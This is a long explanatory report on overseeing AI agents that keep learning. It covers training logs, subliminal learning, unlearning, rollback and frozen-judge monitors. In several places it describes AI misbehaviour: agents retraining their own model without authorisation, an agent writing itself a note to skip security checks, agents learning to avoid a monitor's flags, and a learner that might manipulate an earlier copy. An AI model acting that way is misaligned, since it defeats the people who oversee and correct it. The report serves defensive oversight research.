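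OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction in Codex to limit the model's mentions of goblins.

These cases show which records matter, although they involved ordinary releases rather than continual learning. OpenAI could trace the habit because it still had the training answers, the scores from each reward, the instructions in use at the time and measurements from different points in training. A list of influential examples might have been less helpful, because it could have turned up thousands of answers mentioning goblins without showing why they had scored well.

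The evidence for the reward's role is good but not conclusive. OpenAI doesn't report training a model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without. It also made several fixes together, so their separate effects are hard to judge. Better records would not have started the investigation any sooner, because someone had to notice the goblins before anyone could ask which reward favoured them. OpenAI retired the personality about four months after the first clear sign. In that time, an agent that updates every five hours would go through nearly 600 updates.

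### When the data looks harmless

OpenAI could search its training data for the word "goblin", but there is no such word to find in subliminal learning, where a trait passes between models through seemingly unrelated data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and tests its limits.

An experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The experimenter fine-tunes a "student" model on the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction about cats. When the experimenter then asks the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers that it is the cat.

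Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile in the open models they studied. It depended on LoRA, a common way to train adapters, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Even with LoRA, it was weak or absent when the adapter was too small or too large. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, and in 12.9% without those instructions.

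This is only partly reassuring. Adapters take the fewest resources to give each user separate learned weights, so they are a likely choice for a continual learner. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and models from the GPT-4.1 family, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The prompt's importance creates another problem for regression suites, because a test whose instructions differ from those used in training could miss the trait.

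The log should record where data came from, even when its content looks harmless. Each entry should include the teacher model and its instructions, the student's instructions during training, and the size of the adapter. The log should also preserve the exact data, because a new dataset from the same teacher might not reproduce the effect. Nief and colleagues found that random variation in generating the numbers mattered much more than random variation in training on them.

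*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) gives a more direct reason to record the teacher, the model that generated the data. The paper studies datasets that carry a hidden bias even with every explicit mention of it removed. Its method compares the overall meaning of the answers with that of clean answers and looks for the topic that best matches the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when the teacher was known and 0.46 when it wasn't. Different teachers seem to express the same bias through different words.

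A record of teachers is useful even if no test can detect the bias. If a developer later learns that one teacher was compromised, it can look up every dataset that teacher produced and every model that learned from those datasets.

### Privacy, volume and unrecorded changes

A log that links every lesson to a conversation contains a lot of private information. European data protection law often gives people the right to have their personal data erased, which is hard to do if the log is designed so that nobody can remove anything. One solution is to store each conversation outside the log, encrypted with its own key, and put only a hash in the log. The developer can then erase a conversation by destroying its key. The hash should also cover some random text that is destroyed along with the key. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash.

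An agent keeps what it learned from a conversation even after the conversation is erased. The log can help by listing the notes and training runs that used the conversation. But once the conversation is gone, nobody can investigate its effects, so a developer may have to choose between protecting a user's privacy and being able to fully explain a later failure. Any legal duty to keep logs would add to this conflict.

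Storage is a smaller problem, at least for a shared model. If the model were updated every five hours, each time on five billion tokens of text at about four bytes per token, a year of source data would take up about 35 terabytes, which a large company can easily store. If a million separate learners updated at that rate, saving a 100-megabyte adapter after each update would take 175 petabytes a year. In either case, people could read only a tiny fraction of the entries, so the developer needs good search tools and some automatic checks, such as an alert when one user's conversations lead to an unusual number of updates.

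The most serious gaps come from changes that are never logged. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which agents doing routine maintenance retrained the model they ran on, and warns of lasting changes that were "never separately authorized". A server can catch some unlogged changes by regularly hashing the weights it is running and comparing the result with the latest log entry. A mismatch shows that the weights have changed, but not what the model learned or what it learned from.

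Unrecorded memory is harder to catch, because an agent can leave itself information in places that nobody thinks of as memory. If the coding assistant writes "skip the security check, it always fails" in a code comment, it and other agents working on the same code may read and follow that comment next week. To record this kind of memory, the developer would have to log every file that an agent writes and later reads, including customers' files.

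## When can a learned change be undone?

A developer can undo everything an agent has learned since a certain date if it saved a copy of the agent before then. Removing one bad lesson while keeping the good ones is much harder. If the lesson is stored in text notes, the developer can often remove it, but must also find whatever the agent later wrote because of the bad note. If the lesson is in the weights, the only dependable method is to retrain from a copy that predates it. Restoring an old copy or removing a lesson doesn't reverse the payments the agent has made or the emails it has sent, so somebody has to deal with those separately.

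The difficulty also depends on where the agent stores what it learns. In the table, "add-on module" means an adapter or something similar.

| Operation | Text memory | Add-on module | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a whole snapshot | Copy back the old files | Load the old module, or switch it off | Load the old weights |
| Remove one change, keep later ones | Delete the note and everything derived from it | Retrain the module from before the change | Retrain the model from before the change |
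| Find outside effects to repair | Check actions taken with the note in context | Check actions taken with the module loaded | Check every action since the update |

Researchers have mostly worked on helping agents remember. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes.

### Restoring a snapshot

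Suppose a shared model updates every five hours. It starts granting unreasonable refunds, and staff don't notice for ten days. All 48 updates from that period are suspect, since the first may have caused the problem and the others built on it. If the developer deletes snapshots after seven days, it has about 33 left, and none is clean because the oldest dates from three days after the trouble began. The developer can still go back to the release snapshot if it kept that separately, but the model then loses everything it has learned since release.

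So the archive has to cover a longer period than it takes to notice a problem. Noticing one could take more than ten days, since ChatGPT's goblin habit went on for months.

Storage costs vary enormously between designs. The table assumes an update every five hours, or 1,752 a year, and a full copy each time.

| What the developer saves | One snapshot | A year of snapshots |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 text notes of 1 kilobyte each | 0.5 megabytes | 0.9 gigabytes |
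| An add-on module | 100 megabytes | 175 gigabytes |
| A trillion weights at two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 3.5 petabytes |

A snapshot from which training can resume exactly takes more space, because it must also include the running averages of past adjustments that training software usually keeps. *Unlearning at Scale* (X, 2025) points out that two models with the same weights but different averages will learn differently from then on. Adam, a common training method, keeps two of these averages for each weight, so saving them at the same precision as the weights would triple the archive to about 10.5 petabytes.

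The developer doesn't need to keep every copy, though. It could keep every snapshot from the past week, one a day from the rest of the past three months, and one a week from the rest of the past year. That is about 156 snapshots, or 312 terabytes of weights. In the refund example, the developer would have a clean copy from at most a day before the trouble began. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, this archive would cost about $6,200 a month, which is very little for a company that can retrain a trillion-weight model every five hours.

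Privacy may limit the archive more than cost does. An old snapshot can contain data that users have since asked the developer to delete, and the developer has to delete it again after restoring the snapshot. Deleting data is fairly easy when it is stored in notes, but not when it is stored in weights.

When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it removed the flattery but also lost the update's fresher data. A rollback also leaves the cause of the problem in place. If refunds still earn high ratings, the restored agent can learn the same behavior again, so the developer should pause learning until it has fixed the reward.

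### Why one lesson is hard to remove

It might seem that a developer could avoid these losses by subtracting the bad update. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before two updates, and let $\Delta_i(\theta)$ be the change that the $i$-th batch of data produces when training starts from weights $\theta$. After both updates, the weights are

$$\theta_2 = \theta_0 + \Delta_1(\theta_0) + \Delta_2\big(\theta_0 + \Delta_1(\theta_0)\big).$$

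If the first batch was bad, the developer can calculate $\Delta_1(\theta_0)$ from two snapshots and subtract it, which leaves $\theta_0 + \Delta_2(\theta_0 + \Delta_1(\theta_0))$. A model that had never seen the first batch would be at $\theta_0 + \Delta_2(\theta_0)$. The results differ because training computed the second change from weights that the first had already moved. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives this dependence as one of the main reasons why models are hard to correct. After 47 further updates, the developer can't assume that the difference is small. An add-on module that is trained repeatedly has the same problem, although retraining it takes less computing.

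Text memories depend on each other too, but people can trace the connections. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code. The assistant puts the code in a summary of the day and in a separate fact, and a week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. If Alice asks it to forget her message, deleting only the message leaves three copies of the code.

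In the main test, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights wrote memories of ten long conversations. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and the current encryption keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets. Giving each item its own key and destroying the forgotten item's key still left 67 secrets in the memories derived from those items. With the researchers' own system, Linera, the attacker recovered none. Linera calculates each memory's key partly from the keys of everything the model was reading when it wrote that memory, so destroying the original message's key makes all memories derived from it, directly or indirectly, unreadable, including those in backups, without anyone having to find them.

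Ameur and colleagues designed Linera for privacy, but a developer could use the same family tree to remove a harmful lesson. The drawback is that it also removes a lot of harmless material. If an agent writes a memory after reading $f$ earlier messages, and users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f.$$

When the agent summarised whole sessions, each memory depended on more than a hundred messages, and deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of the memories. When it read only four messages at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%. The agent can rewrite the lost memories from what survives, and doing so restored the quality of its answers. How reversible a text memory is therefore depends largely on how much the developer has the agent read before writing it.

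Deleting a message and everything derived from it may not remove the information it contained, because other messages can imply it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) planted 456 secrets in long conversations, then deleted the messages that stated them and everything derived from those messages. Models given the remaining evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. After the memory system chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, models could still work out 39% to 76%, although deleting the right five would always have been enough.

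Asking an agent about deleted information often made the deletion look more successful than it was. One agent answered only 24% of the questions when it had to search its own memory, but 99% when the researchers gave it the evidence. A developer who relied on its answers would have thought the deletion had mostly worked. The researchers deliberately made these secrets possible to infer, so ordinary facts should be easier to remove. But a lesson such as "refunds lead to high ratings" is also easy to infer again from old transcripts.

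Some memory systems keep an outdated note and mark it as invalid, which makes it easy to restore later. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems and found that none enforced such marks in every case. In one scenario, an old rule let a single reviewer approve a software release, and a newer rule forbade it. Two systems returned both rules, one of them only after the researchers changed a setting. These two systems ranked the old rule first in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than two-fifths of trials. The researchers' remedy is to check whether a note is still valid each time the agent reads it.

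The developer first has to know which notes to remove. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks memories by how much they seem to have contributed to past harm. Removing the most suspicious ones made attacks much less successful in two kinds of test. The tests used memories that an attacker had planted, whereas a bad habit from ordinary work may be spread across many otherwise useful notes.

### Retraining without the bad data

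Exact unlearning aims to produce the model that training would have produced without certain data. Bourtoule and colleagues make this faster with SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") training. The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. The developer trains each model on its shard one slice at a time, saving a copy of the model before adding each slice. To remove an item, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from the copy saved before the slice containing the item was added.

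With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled a few removal requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a harder image task, SISA was 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by about 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that drop to about two points.

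These models sorted things into categories, where a vote makes sense. It is much less clear how 20 language models would vote on a long answer, and running 20 models with a trillion weights each would be extremely expensive. The idea suits add-on modules better. A developer could keep one frozen model, train a separate module for each customer, and delete a customer's module to remove everything learned from that customer. This works only if the developer never trained another module while that one was switched on and hasn't merged the modules into the main weights. The drawback is that no module learns from all the customers' experience. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar separation for safety, with stable components for safe behaviour and changeable ones for new learning.

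A developer that prepares from the start can also retrain a single model exactly. X recorded the order of the training data, the random choices and the size of each training step. To delete some examples, he went back to a checkpoint from before the first of them and replayed the training with blanks in their place. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, every weight matched a separate run in which the deleted examples had no effect on training. The extra records took up 0.037% as much space as one checkpoint. However, X trained on a single chip, and large models need thousands, which makes exact repetition much harder.

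Replay is also slow. If $m$ bad examples lie at random points in the training data, the developer must repeat about $m/(m+1)$ of the training on average, which is half for one example and 95% for 20. In the refund example, removing a conversation from the first bad update means repeating all 48 updates. This would take another ten days at the original pace, though it could go faster because the data already exists.

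For an agent that learns on the job, even a perfect replay leaves some effects of the bad conversation in place. It removes that conversation but keeps the later ones, in which customers asked for more refunds because they had heard that the agent granted them. The developer may also fail to find all the bad data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) warns that whatever remains can continue to do harm, so how well retraining works depends on how much of the bad data the developer finds first.

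### Unlearning without retraining

Approximate unlearning adjusts the current weights directly. One common method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. It takes far less computing than a replay, but it often hides knowledge without removing it.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 models that other researchers had made forget facts about invented authors, using eight methods. They looked inside the models for signs of the invented authors' names when the models no longer said them. In 85% of the models, the names were more accessible than in a model that had never learned the facts. The more accessible the names were, the faster the model recovered its knowledge with further training. Song and colleagues then trained models to do well on this test. The scores improved, but the models recovered more of the forgotten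 knowledge afterwards. The test is therefore useful for checking whether a learned change has been undone, but developers shouldn't train models to do well on it.

Newer methods help only somewhat. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports better resistance to relearning than several older methods, though less than retraining achieves. In *BLADE* (2026), both the new method and a strong competing method performed worse after a single pass of training on the forgotten data. This weakness matters for a continual learner because it never stops training. Ordinary work should bring back forgotten material more slowly than these tests do, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

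A model can also forget a bad lesson without recovering what it knew before. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on false facts about 50 famous people, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Gradient ascent removed the false facts well but restored the true ones poorly. Negative preference optimization did both in most cases, and worked best for facts the model had originally been confident about. These experiments test facts, which have right answers. It would be harder to tell whether a model that had learned to flatter people had returned to its old level of honesty.

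### Holding an update back

A change is easiest to undo before anything else depends on it. Reversible updating extends the rule for regression suites to every kind of change, so that nothing takes effect until it has passed a check. For example, a new note stays in a separate folder until it is checked, and the developer deletes it if it fails. The system can also check single experiences, learning nothing from an answer that a monitor rejects.

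The check might be a regression suite, a person's approval or a trial with a few users. Any of these could miss a problem that took ten days to notice in full use. A trial with 1% of users produces complaints at about a hundredth of the usual rate, so noticing the same problem could take much longer. Holding every update that long would leave most users with an agent weeks out of date.

Delaying updates also causes problems when several are waiting at once. With a one-day delay and an update every five hours, about five are waiting at any time. If each update builds on the one before, rejecting the first invalidates the rest, but if they all start from the approved version, the agent can't build on its latest lessons. Notes are easier to handle because most don't depend on each other, and the delay can vary with the risk. A note about date formats could take effect at once, while a note about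 who may approve payments waits for a person to review it.

### What rollback cannot reach

Computer scientists have long known that restoring a program doesn't undo what it has already sent to the outside world. *ACRFence* (2026) calls this the "output commit problem" and shows why it is worse with language model agents. Suppose an agent pays a bill and the developer then restores a snapshot from before the payment. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it may pay again. When ordinary software repeats a payment, the second request is identical to the first, so it can often be recognized as a duplicate and blocked. But the agents in the paper's experiments wrote slightly different requests after a restore, so checks for duplicates didn't catch them.

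*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security study of five agent frameworks in which restoring a checkpoint led to double payments, unauthorised forwarding of emails and a way around a malware check. Developers should therefore keep the record of an agent's actions outside the checkpoint, so that rolling back what the agent has learned doesn't also erase its knowledge of what it has done. *ACRFence* proposes comparing each irreversible action with such a record after a restore, though the paper doesn't test a working version.

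People then have to repair the effects directly. They can ask for a payment back, change a leaked password or send a correction to everyone who received a misleading email, but they can't make a stolen document secret again. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that people can trace a bad record to a limited list of effects to fix. Developers can also hold actions back, much as they hold back updates. Cordon, one of the systems that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers, keeps outgoing effects in an outbox until they pass a check. The delay is less of a problem for a weekly supplier payment than for a live conversation.

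A lesson may also have spread to other agents, through a shared memory or through training on the first agent's answers. Restoring the first agent doesn't remove the lesson from the others, and it may pick up the lesson from them again. The developer has to pause all the agents that share the memory and clean up their notes before letting them learn again.

### When people don't want the old version back

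A company may have a clean snapshot and still hesitate to restore it, because users can be fond of the faulty version. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who had become attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI made it available again to paying subscribers. GPT-4o was the more sycophantic of the two models on OpenAI's own test. OpenAI was replacing an old model with a new one, not rolling one back, but a rollback could provoke the same protest if it took away a personality that people liked.

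An agent that has learned from someone for months would be harder to give up than a model that is the same for everyone. Businesses would also have practical reasons to object to a rollback. Their agent might no longer know the current procedures, and staff who had stopped doing a task would have to take it over again. If the agent learns through notes, the developer can inspect the recent ones and copy the harmless ones into the restored version, so that users keep most of what the agent knew about their work. If it learns through weight updates, the developer can't do this, and users lose more the longer the developer waits to roll back.

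## Can a frozen copy of the model watch the one that keeps learning?

Developers can roll back a bad update only once they know something has gone wrong. A frozen copy of the model, usually the release snapshot, can help them find out, but it becomes less reliable as the learning agent diverges from it. Developers can use the copy as a yardstick by giving it the same requests as the learner and measuring how much their outputs differ. This can show that the learner has changed, but not whether the change is bad. They can also use the copy as a judge that reads the learner's outputs, reasoning or memory and flags anything that looks wrong. A judge can recognise bad behaviour, but only if it can interpret what the learner is doing.

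### Measuring the distance from the release snapshot

A language model writes by giving every possible next word (strictly, every token) a probability and then picking one. The usual measure of how far two models disagree is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, named after the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. If the release snapshot gives the next word $w$ a probability of $P(w)$ and the learner gives it $Q(w)$, then

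$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_w Q(w) \ln \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give every word the same probability, and positive otherwise.

Suppose the coding assistant from earlier sections is about to say where it will fix a date format, and only three words are possible. The release snapshot gives "output" 80%, "template" 15% and "script" 5%. After the programmer's correction, the learner gives them 10%, 85% and 5%. The divergence is

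$$0.10 \ln \frac{0.10}{0.80} + 0.85 \ln \frac{0.85}{0.15} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.05} \approx 1.27.$$

Suppose someone asks for a program that steals passwords, and the possible first words of the reply are "Sorry", "Sure" and "First". If their probabilities change by the same amounts as before, so that "Sure" goes from 15% to 85%, the divergence is also 1.27. The formula contains only probabilities, so a useful correction and a lost refusal can get the same score. The table adds two more invented cases, in which all other outputs keep their relative shares.

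| What the agent has learned | Change in probability | Divergence |
|---|---|---:|
| To edit the template | "template" from 15% to 85% | 1.27 |
| To help steal passwords | "Sure" from 15% to 85% | 1.27 |
| The name of a new software library | From one in a million to 90% | 12.1 |
| To delete files without asking | From 0.5% to 1% | 0.002 |

Learning one new name produces almost ten times as much divergence as losing a refusal, and doubling the rate of careless deletions produces very little. A limit on total divergence would therefore block a lot of useful learning and allow some harmful changes.

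To estimate the divergence over whole answers, the developer has the learner write many answers, calculates the log probability of each under both models, and averages the differences. This works whether the agent learns by updating its weights or by writing notes. With notes, the learner is the release snapshot with extra text in its context window, so the divergence measures how much that text changes its answers.

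The developer should use a fixed set of requests for at least part of this comparison, because on live traffic the divergence can also rise when users start asking for different things. Measuring each subject separately also helps. Divergence should rise on questions about a customer's own files as the agent learns the job, but it should stay close to zero on requests for malware. A rise on malware requests is worth investigating, even if the cause turns out to be harmless, such as the agent learning to refuse more politely.

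Developers can also use the frozen copy to limit how far the model changes. Many reinforcement learning methods subtract a penalty from the reward as the model diverges from a reference copy, which is one way to bound an update. Such a limit can also hold back useful learning, as Harrington and colleagues found when their model had to learn changed facts.

### Detecting a change from outside

An outsider who can't see the weights may still be able to tell that a company has changed a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a very cheap test that sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in reply, together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes several people's requests at once. They therefore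 repeat the request in two periods and average each token's log probability within each period. Their score is the average gap between the two sets of averages, which is simpler than the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To see whether a gap could be due to chance, they shuffle the replies between the two periods many times and check how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Its overall score was 0.915, where 1 means it always ranks a changed model above an unchanged one and 0.5 is chance. A quiz of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the method's advantage in accuracy is modest. Running the method every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, against $332 for the quiz. The method was also much better at detecting very small changes, including a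 single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

In one small Qwen model, a training step on an adapter moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of full fine-tuning, and such changes were hard to detect with any of the methods. So the test may miss small updates to a learner that uses adapters.

Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 live services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which they had no way to confirm. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two said they couldn't share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. In one case the probabilities had stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them had changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

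A later paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), defines the task as deciding whether a model's parameters are the same at two different times. Those parameters change whenever an agent learns through its weights, so a test that can detect one training step would raise an alarm after nearly every update.

It is more useful for finding changes that should not have happened. If the outputs changed on Tuesday but the log shows no update that day, either the log is incomplete or something else has gone wrong, such as a server fault. Chauvin and colleagues point to three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X got a version with altered standing instructions. The company blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. An hourly test could give outsiders an early sign of such a change if the service returns log probabilities, but only 23% of the services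 that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned them.

The test would also miss most learning through notes. An agent that receives the letter "x" has no reason to retrieve a note about suppliers, so its reply would look the same as before. To detect that kind of learning, the developer has to send requests that lead the agent to retrieve its notes.

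### Why a fixed judge is attractive

To judge whether a change is harmful, a developer can give a frozen copy of the model a record of the learner's actions and have it score how suspicious they look. The system alerts a person or holds the action back if the score exceeds a threshold.

A frozen judge is useful mainly because the developer has to test it only once. Its weights don't change, so its accuracy on a fixed set of records should stay the same, and a rise in its scores must come from the learner or the work people give the learner. The judge also doesn't need access to the learner's weights, so it still works if the learner's design changes.

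The agent's reasoning and memory can give the judge more evidence. In the example by Mao and colleagues, the decluttering advice might seem only strange on its own, but the agent's note would show where it came from. Some safety researchers think that what an agent chooses to remember may be better evidence of its values than its answers are, because it is harder to fake, but nobody seems to have tested this. If the agent's memory isn't text, the judge loses this evidence, and the written reasoning may also become less informative because the agent can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

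A frozen copy of the released model, used as a judge, is designed to catch changes in the model that keeps learning, but it shares the faults the model had at release. For example, a frozen copy of the GPT-4o version that flattered users would probably have rated flattery as mostly acceptable.

### How a judge ages

A frozen judge's knowledge goes out of date as the work it checks changes. The judge may flag a harmless command, or miss a harmful one, because the software involved didn't exist when the developer froze the judge. It may also fall behind in ability as the learner gets better at writing code with flaws too subtle for the judge to detect.

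The best available evidence on ageing comes from Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained models, called judges, to pick the correct one of two answers to the same question. Some judges learned from the answers of older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard maths problems at the first attempt. Others learned from the answers of newer, stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. They tested nine combinations of judge model and training method.

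On the maths problems, all nine judges trained on weak answers were less accurate on strong ones. Retraining on strong answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, although the gain was very small for one of the three training methods. Results were similar on a broader set of questions covering subjects such as law and psychology.

A judge loses accuracy when the answers are unlike those it learned from. With one exception, judges that had learned from strong models' answers were worse on weak models' answers, which should have been easier to judge. So strong models' more convincing mistakes can't be the whole explanation for the loss of accuracy. A continual learner could cause this problem even if it became different without becoming more capable.

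These judges checked whether answers were correct, not whether behaviour was dishonest or dangerous, and the models were small by 2026 standards. The experiment also compared two groups of models, so it can't show how many months a judge stays reliable. No published experiment seems to follow a fixed safety monitor while one agent keeps learning. A developer with an archive of monthly snapshots could run one fairly easily by having people label actions from each snapshot and then having the same monitor judge all of those actions.

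A frozen judge's age should matter less for crude harms. It can notice that an agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger without being a brilliant programmer. Some other checks don't need up-to-date knowledge at all. A judge that doesn't know this month's refund policy can still check whether the agent treats two customers the same when only their names differ. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. It can reveal inconsistency, but an agent that gives everyone an unreasonable refund would pass.

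### Replacing the judge

The obvious remedy is to periodically replace the judge with a newer snapshot that has passed the full set of tests. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on newer answers judged old answers nearly as well as the judges they replaced, and sometimes better. A developer might therefore lose little by switching, although the judges in that study had learned from answers known to be right or wrong.

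A judge made from a snapshot of the learner has the faults the learner had at that point. If the agent has gradually learned to refund every complaint, a judge made from last week's version will probably approve those refunds. The judges could also drift slowly, each slightly more lenient than the last. The developer should therefore test every new judge on a fixed set of old records that people have already labelled, as well as on recent ones.

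The developer can avoid much of this risk by refreshing the judge from the original release snapshot instead. They train that snapshot on recent records that people have labelled, without using any of the learner's weights, so the judge becomes familiar with the learner's current work without inheriting its habits. This is closer to what Singh and colleagues did. They trained an existing judge further on newer answers, and for two of the three models they tried, it did about as well on those answers as a judge trained on them from the start. Maths problems like theirs have known answers, but somebody has to decide whether a refund was reasonable. Labels that come from the learner or its satisfied users would bring back the original problem.

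A developer can also keep several judges of different ages, such as one from the release, one from six months ago and one from last month. If only the oldest objects to a payment, either the payment follows a legitimate procedure introduced after that judge was frozen, or the newer judges have learned to accept something they shouldn't. This is most useful when disagreements are rare enough for a person to investigate them all. It also takes more computation, since all three judges must read every action, and judges that descend from the same model will miss some of the same problems whatever their ages.

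### Giving the judge the learner's memories

Suppose an agent pays a supplier's invoice into an account that the company has never used. The agent has a note from June that the supplier changed banks. Without that note, the judge can't tell a routine payment from a fraud. It will either flag many legitimate actions or ignore the fact that an account is new.

The developer can give the judge read-only access to the notes, so it sees what the agent saw but can't write anything for the agent to read later. If the log records which notes the agent read, the judge can skip the rest.

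However, the notes may also mislead the judge. Zhao and colleagues found that memories of ordinary work led models to carry out more harmful requests. They tested models as agents, not judges, so the effect may not carry over. But text that changes a frozen agent's behaviour could also change a frozen judge's verdicts, because they depend on what the judge reads even though its weights stay the same.

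A sensible compromise is to have the judge score each important action twice, once with the notes and once without. If a payment looks suspicious only without the notes, someone should check the note that makes it look acceptable. For the new bank account, this means phoning the supplier. Scoring twice doubles the computation needed for judging and could produce too many alerts if the agent relies on its notes all the time, so the developer might do it only for actions that are hard to reverse. If the agent has learned through its weights, there are no notes to give the judge, so it has to score actions without what the agent has learned.

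### Old thresholds

Developers usually set the alert threshold by testing the judge on records from the release snapshot. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor set up this way may raise false alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle correctly.

A small rise in the false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who review the alerts. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The judge catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, so reviewers receive about 1,090 alerts, and one in 12 is real. The agent then learns to use tools the judge has never seen, and the false-alarm rate rises to 4%. Reviewers now receive nearly 4,100 alerts, and only one in 45 is real.

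The team could raise the threshold until the number of alerts returns to normal, but the judge would then miss more harmful actions. A rule that adjusted the threshold to keep alerts at about 1,000 a day would be worse, because it would also hide a real increase in harm. The team would do better to set the threshold using recent actions that people have labelled.

The developer can check how much the judge still catches by mixing records of known harmful actions into the ones it reviews. If it normally flags 180 out of 200 such records and one week flags only 160, the drop is very unlikely to be chance. These test records should look like the learner's current work, because the judge could keep flagging all of last year's examples while missing the same behaviour in a new form.

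### When the learner sees the verdicts

A judge can also lose its value because the agent learns from it. If the agent finds out which of its actions the judge flagged, it can learn to avoid being flagged, with or without behaving better, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. A penalty from a judge could have the same effect as the one Cursor's Composer learned to avoid. The judge's scores would improve whether or not the agent's behavior did, so they would no longer be good evidence of safety.

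The usual answer is one-way access, in which the judge reads the learning agent's work but the agent gets nothing back from the judge. The developer would keep the scores, the judge's instructions and any discussion of them out of every file the agent can open. This is simple if the judge only sends reports to people, but much harder if it can stop an action, because an agent whose payment fails has learned something about the verdict.

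A partial solution is for the agent to learn nothing from episodes in which the judge stepped in. Suppose 2% of the agent's answers are harmful, and the judge rejects 90% of those and 1% of the others. If the agent learns only from accepted answers, the harmful share of its lessons falls from one in 50 to about one in 490. But the harmful lessons that remain are all of the kind the judge misses, so over many updates the agent's remaining bad habits could become harder for that judge to see. If people or a different kind of monitor occasionally review randomly chosen actions, the developer has some chance of noticing. The agent shouldn't automatically learn from those reviews either, or they will gradually become less useful in the same way.

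### When the learner has moved far beyond its copy

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers a stronger version of the frozen judge, in which developers regularly start up an earlier copy of an AI and let it veto some of what the later version does. He thinks this is reasonable and may even be a good idea, but that it guarantees nothing. The later version might trick or manipulate the earlier one, or it might have changed for the better, in which case the earlier version would hold it back.

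He compares the problem to that of a new president who wants to stay honest. She can give an accountant her bank passwords and ask the accountant to report her if anything looks wrong, and she can meet regularly with a friend she trusts. These may help a little, but she has no reliable way to control what she will want in a few years.

Byrnes is writing about future AI that would learn continuously, as a brain does, and he expects it to differ greatly from today's language models. His objection applies more to a language model agent the more that learning can change the agent. If the agent's only lasting change is a file of twenty notes, its release snapshot is the same model without the notes, so the agent has no large gap in ability to exploit. But after a year of unlimited updates to the agent's weights, the snapshot might understand the agent's work about as well as a new trainee understands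 an expert's.

The learner's divergence from the release snapshot can show when the judge is due for a check. If the learner's answers have become very unlikely under the snapshot, the judge is evaluating text unlike anything the developer tested it on. The developer can then have people label some recent work and compare the judge's verdicts with those labels. Divergence doesn't measure ability, though, so the developer should also check the judge on a fixed schedule.

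The risk that the old copy holds back a better version is easier to manage if the copy raises an alarm instead of vetoing changes, because a person can overrule the alarm. But that person then has to tell an improvement from a manipulation, and they may not be able to if the learner has become more capable than both its old copy and the people in charge.

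## Can evaluators forecast where a learning system is heading?

A judge that watches a learning agent can react only to changes that have already happened. A forecast would give the developer time to step in before a change happens. So far, researchers have predicted only simple behaviours that a model picks up within a single context window, and nobody seems to have published a working forecast for an agent that learns through notes or weight updates.

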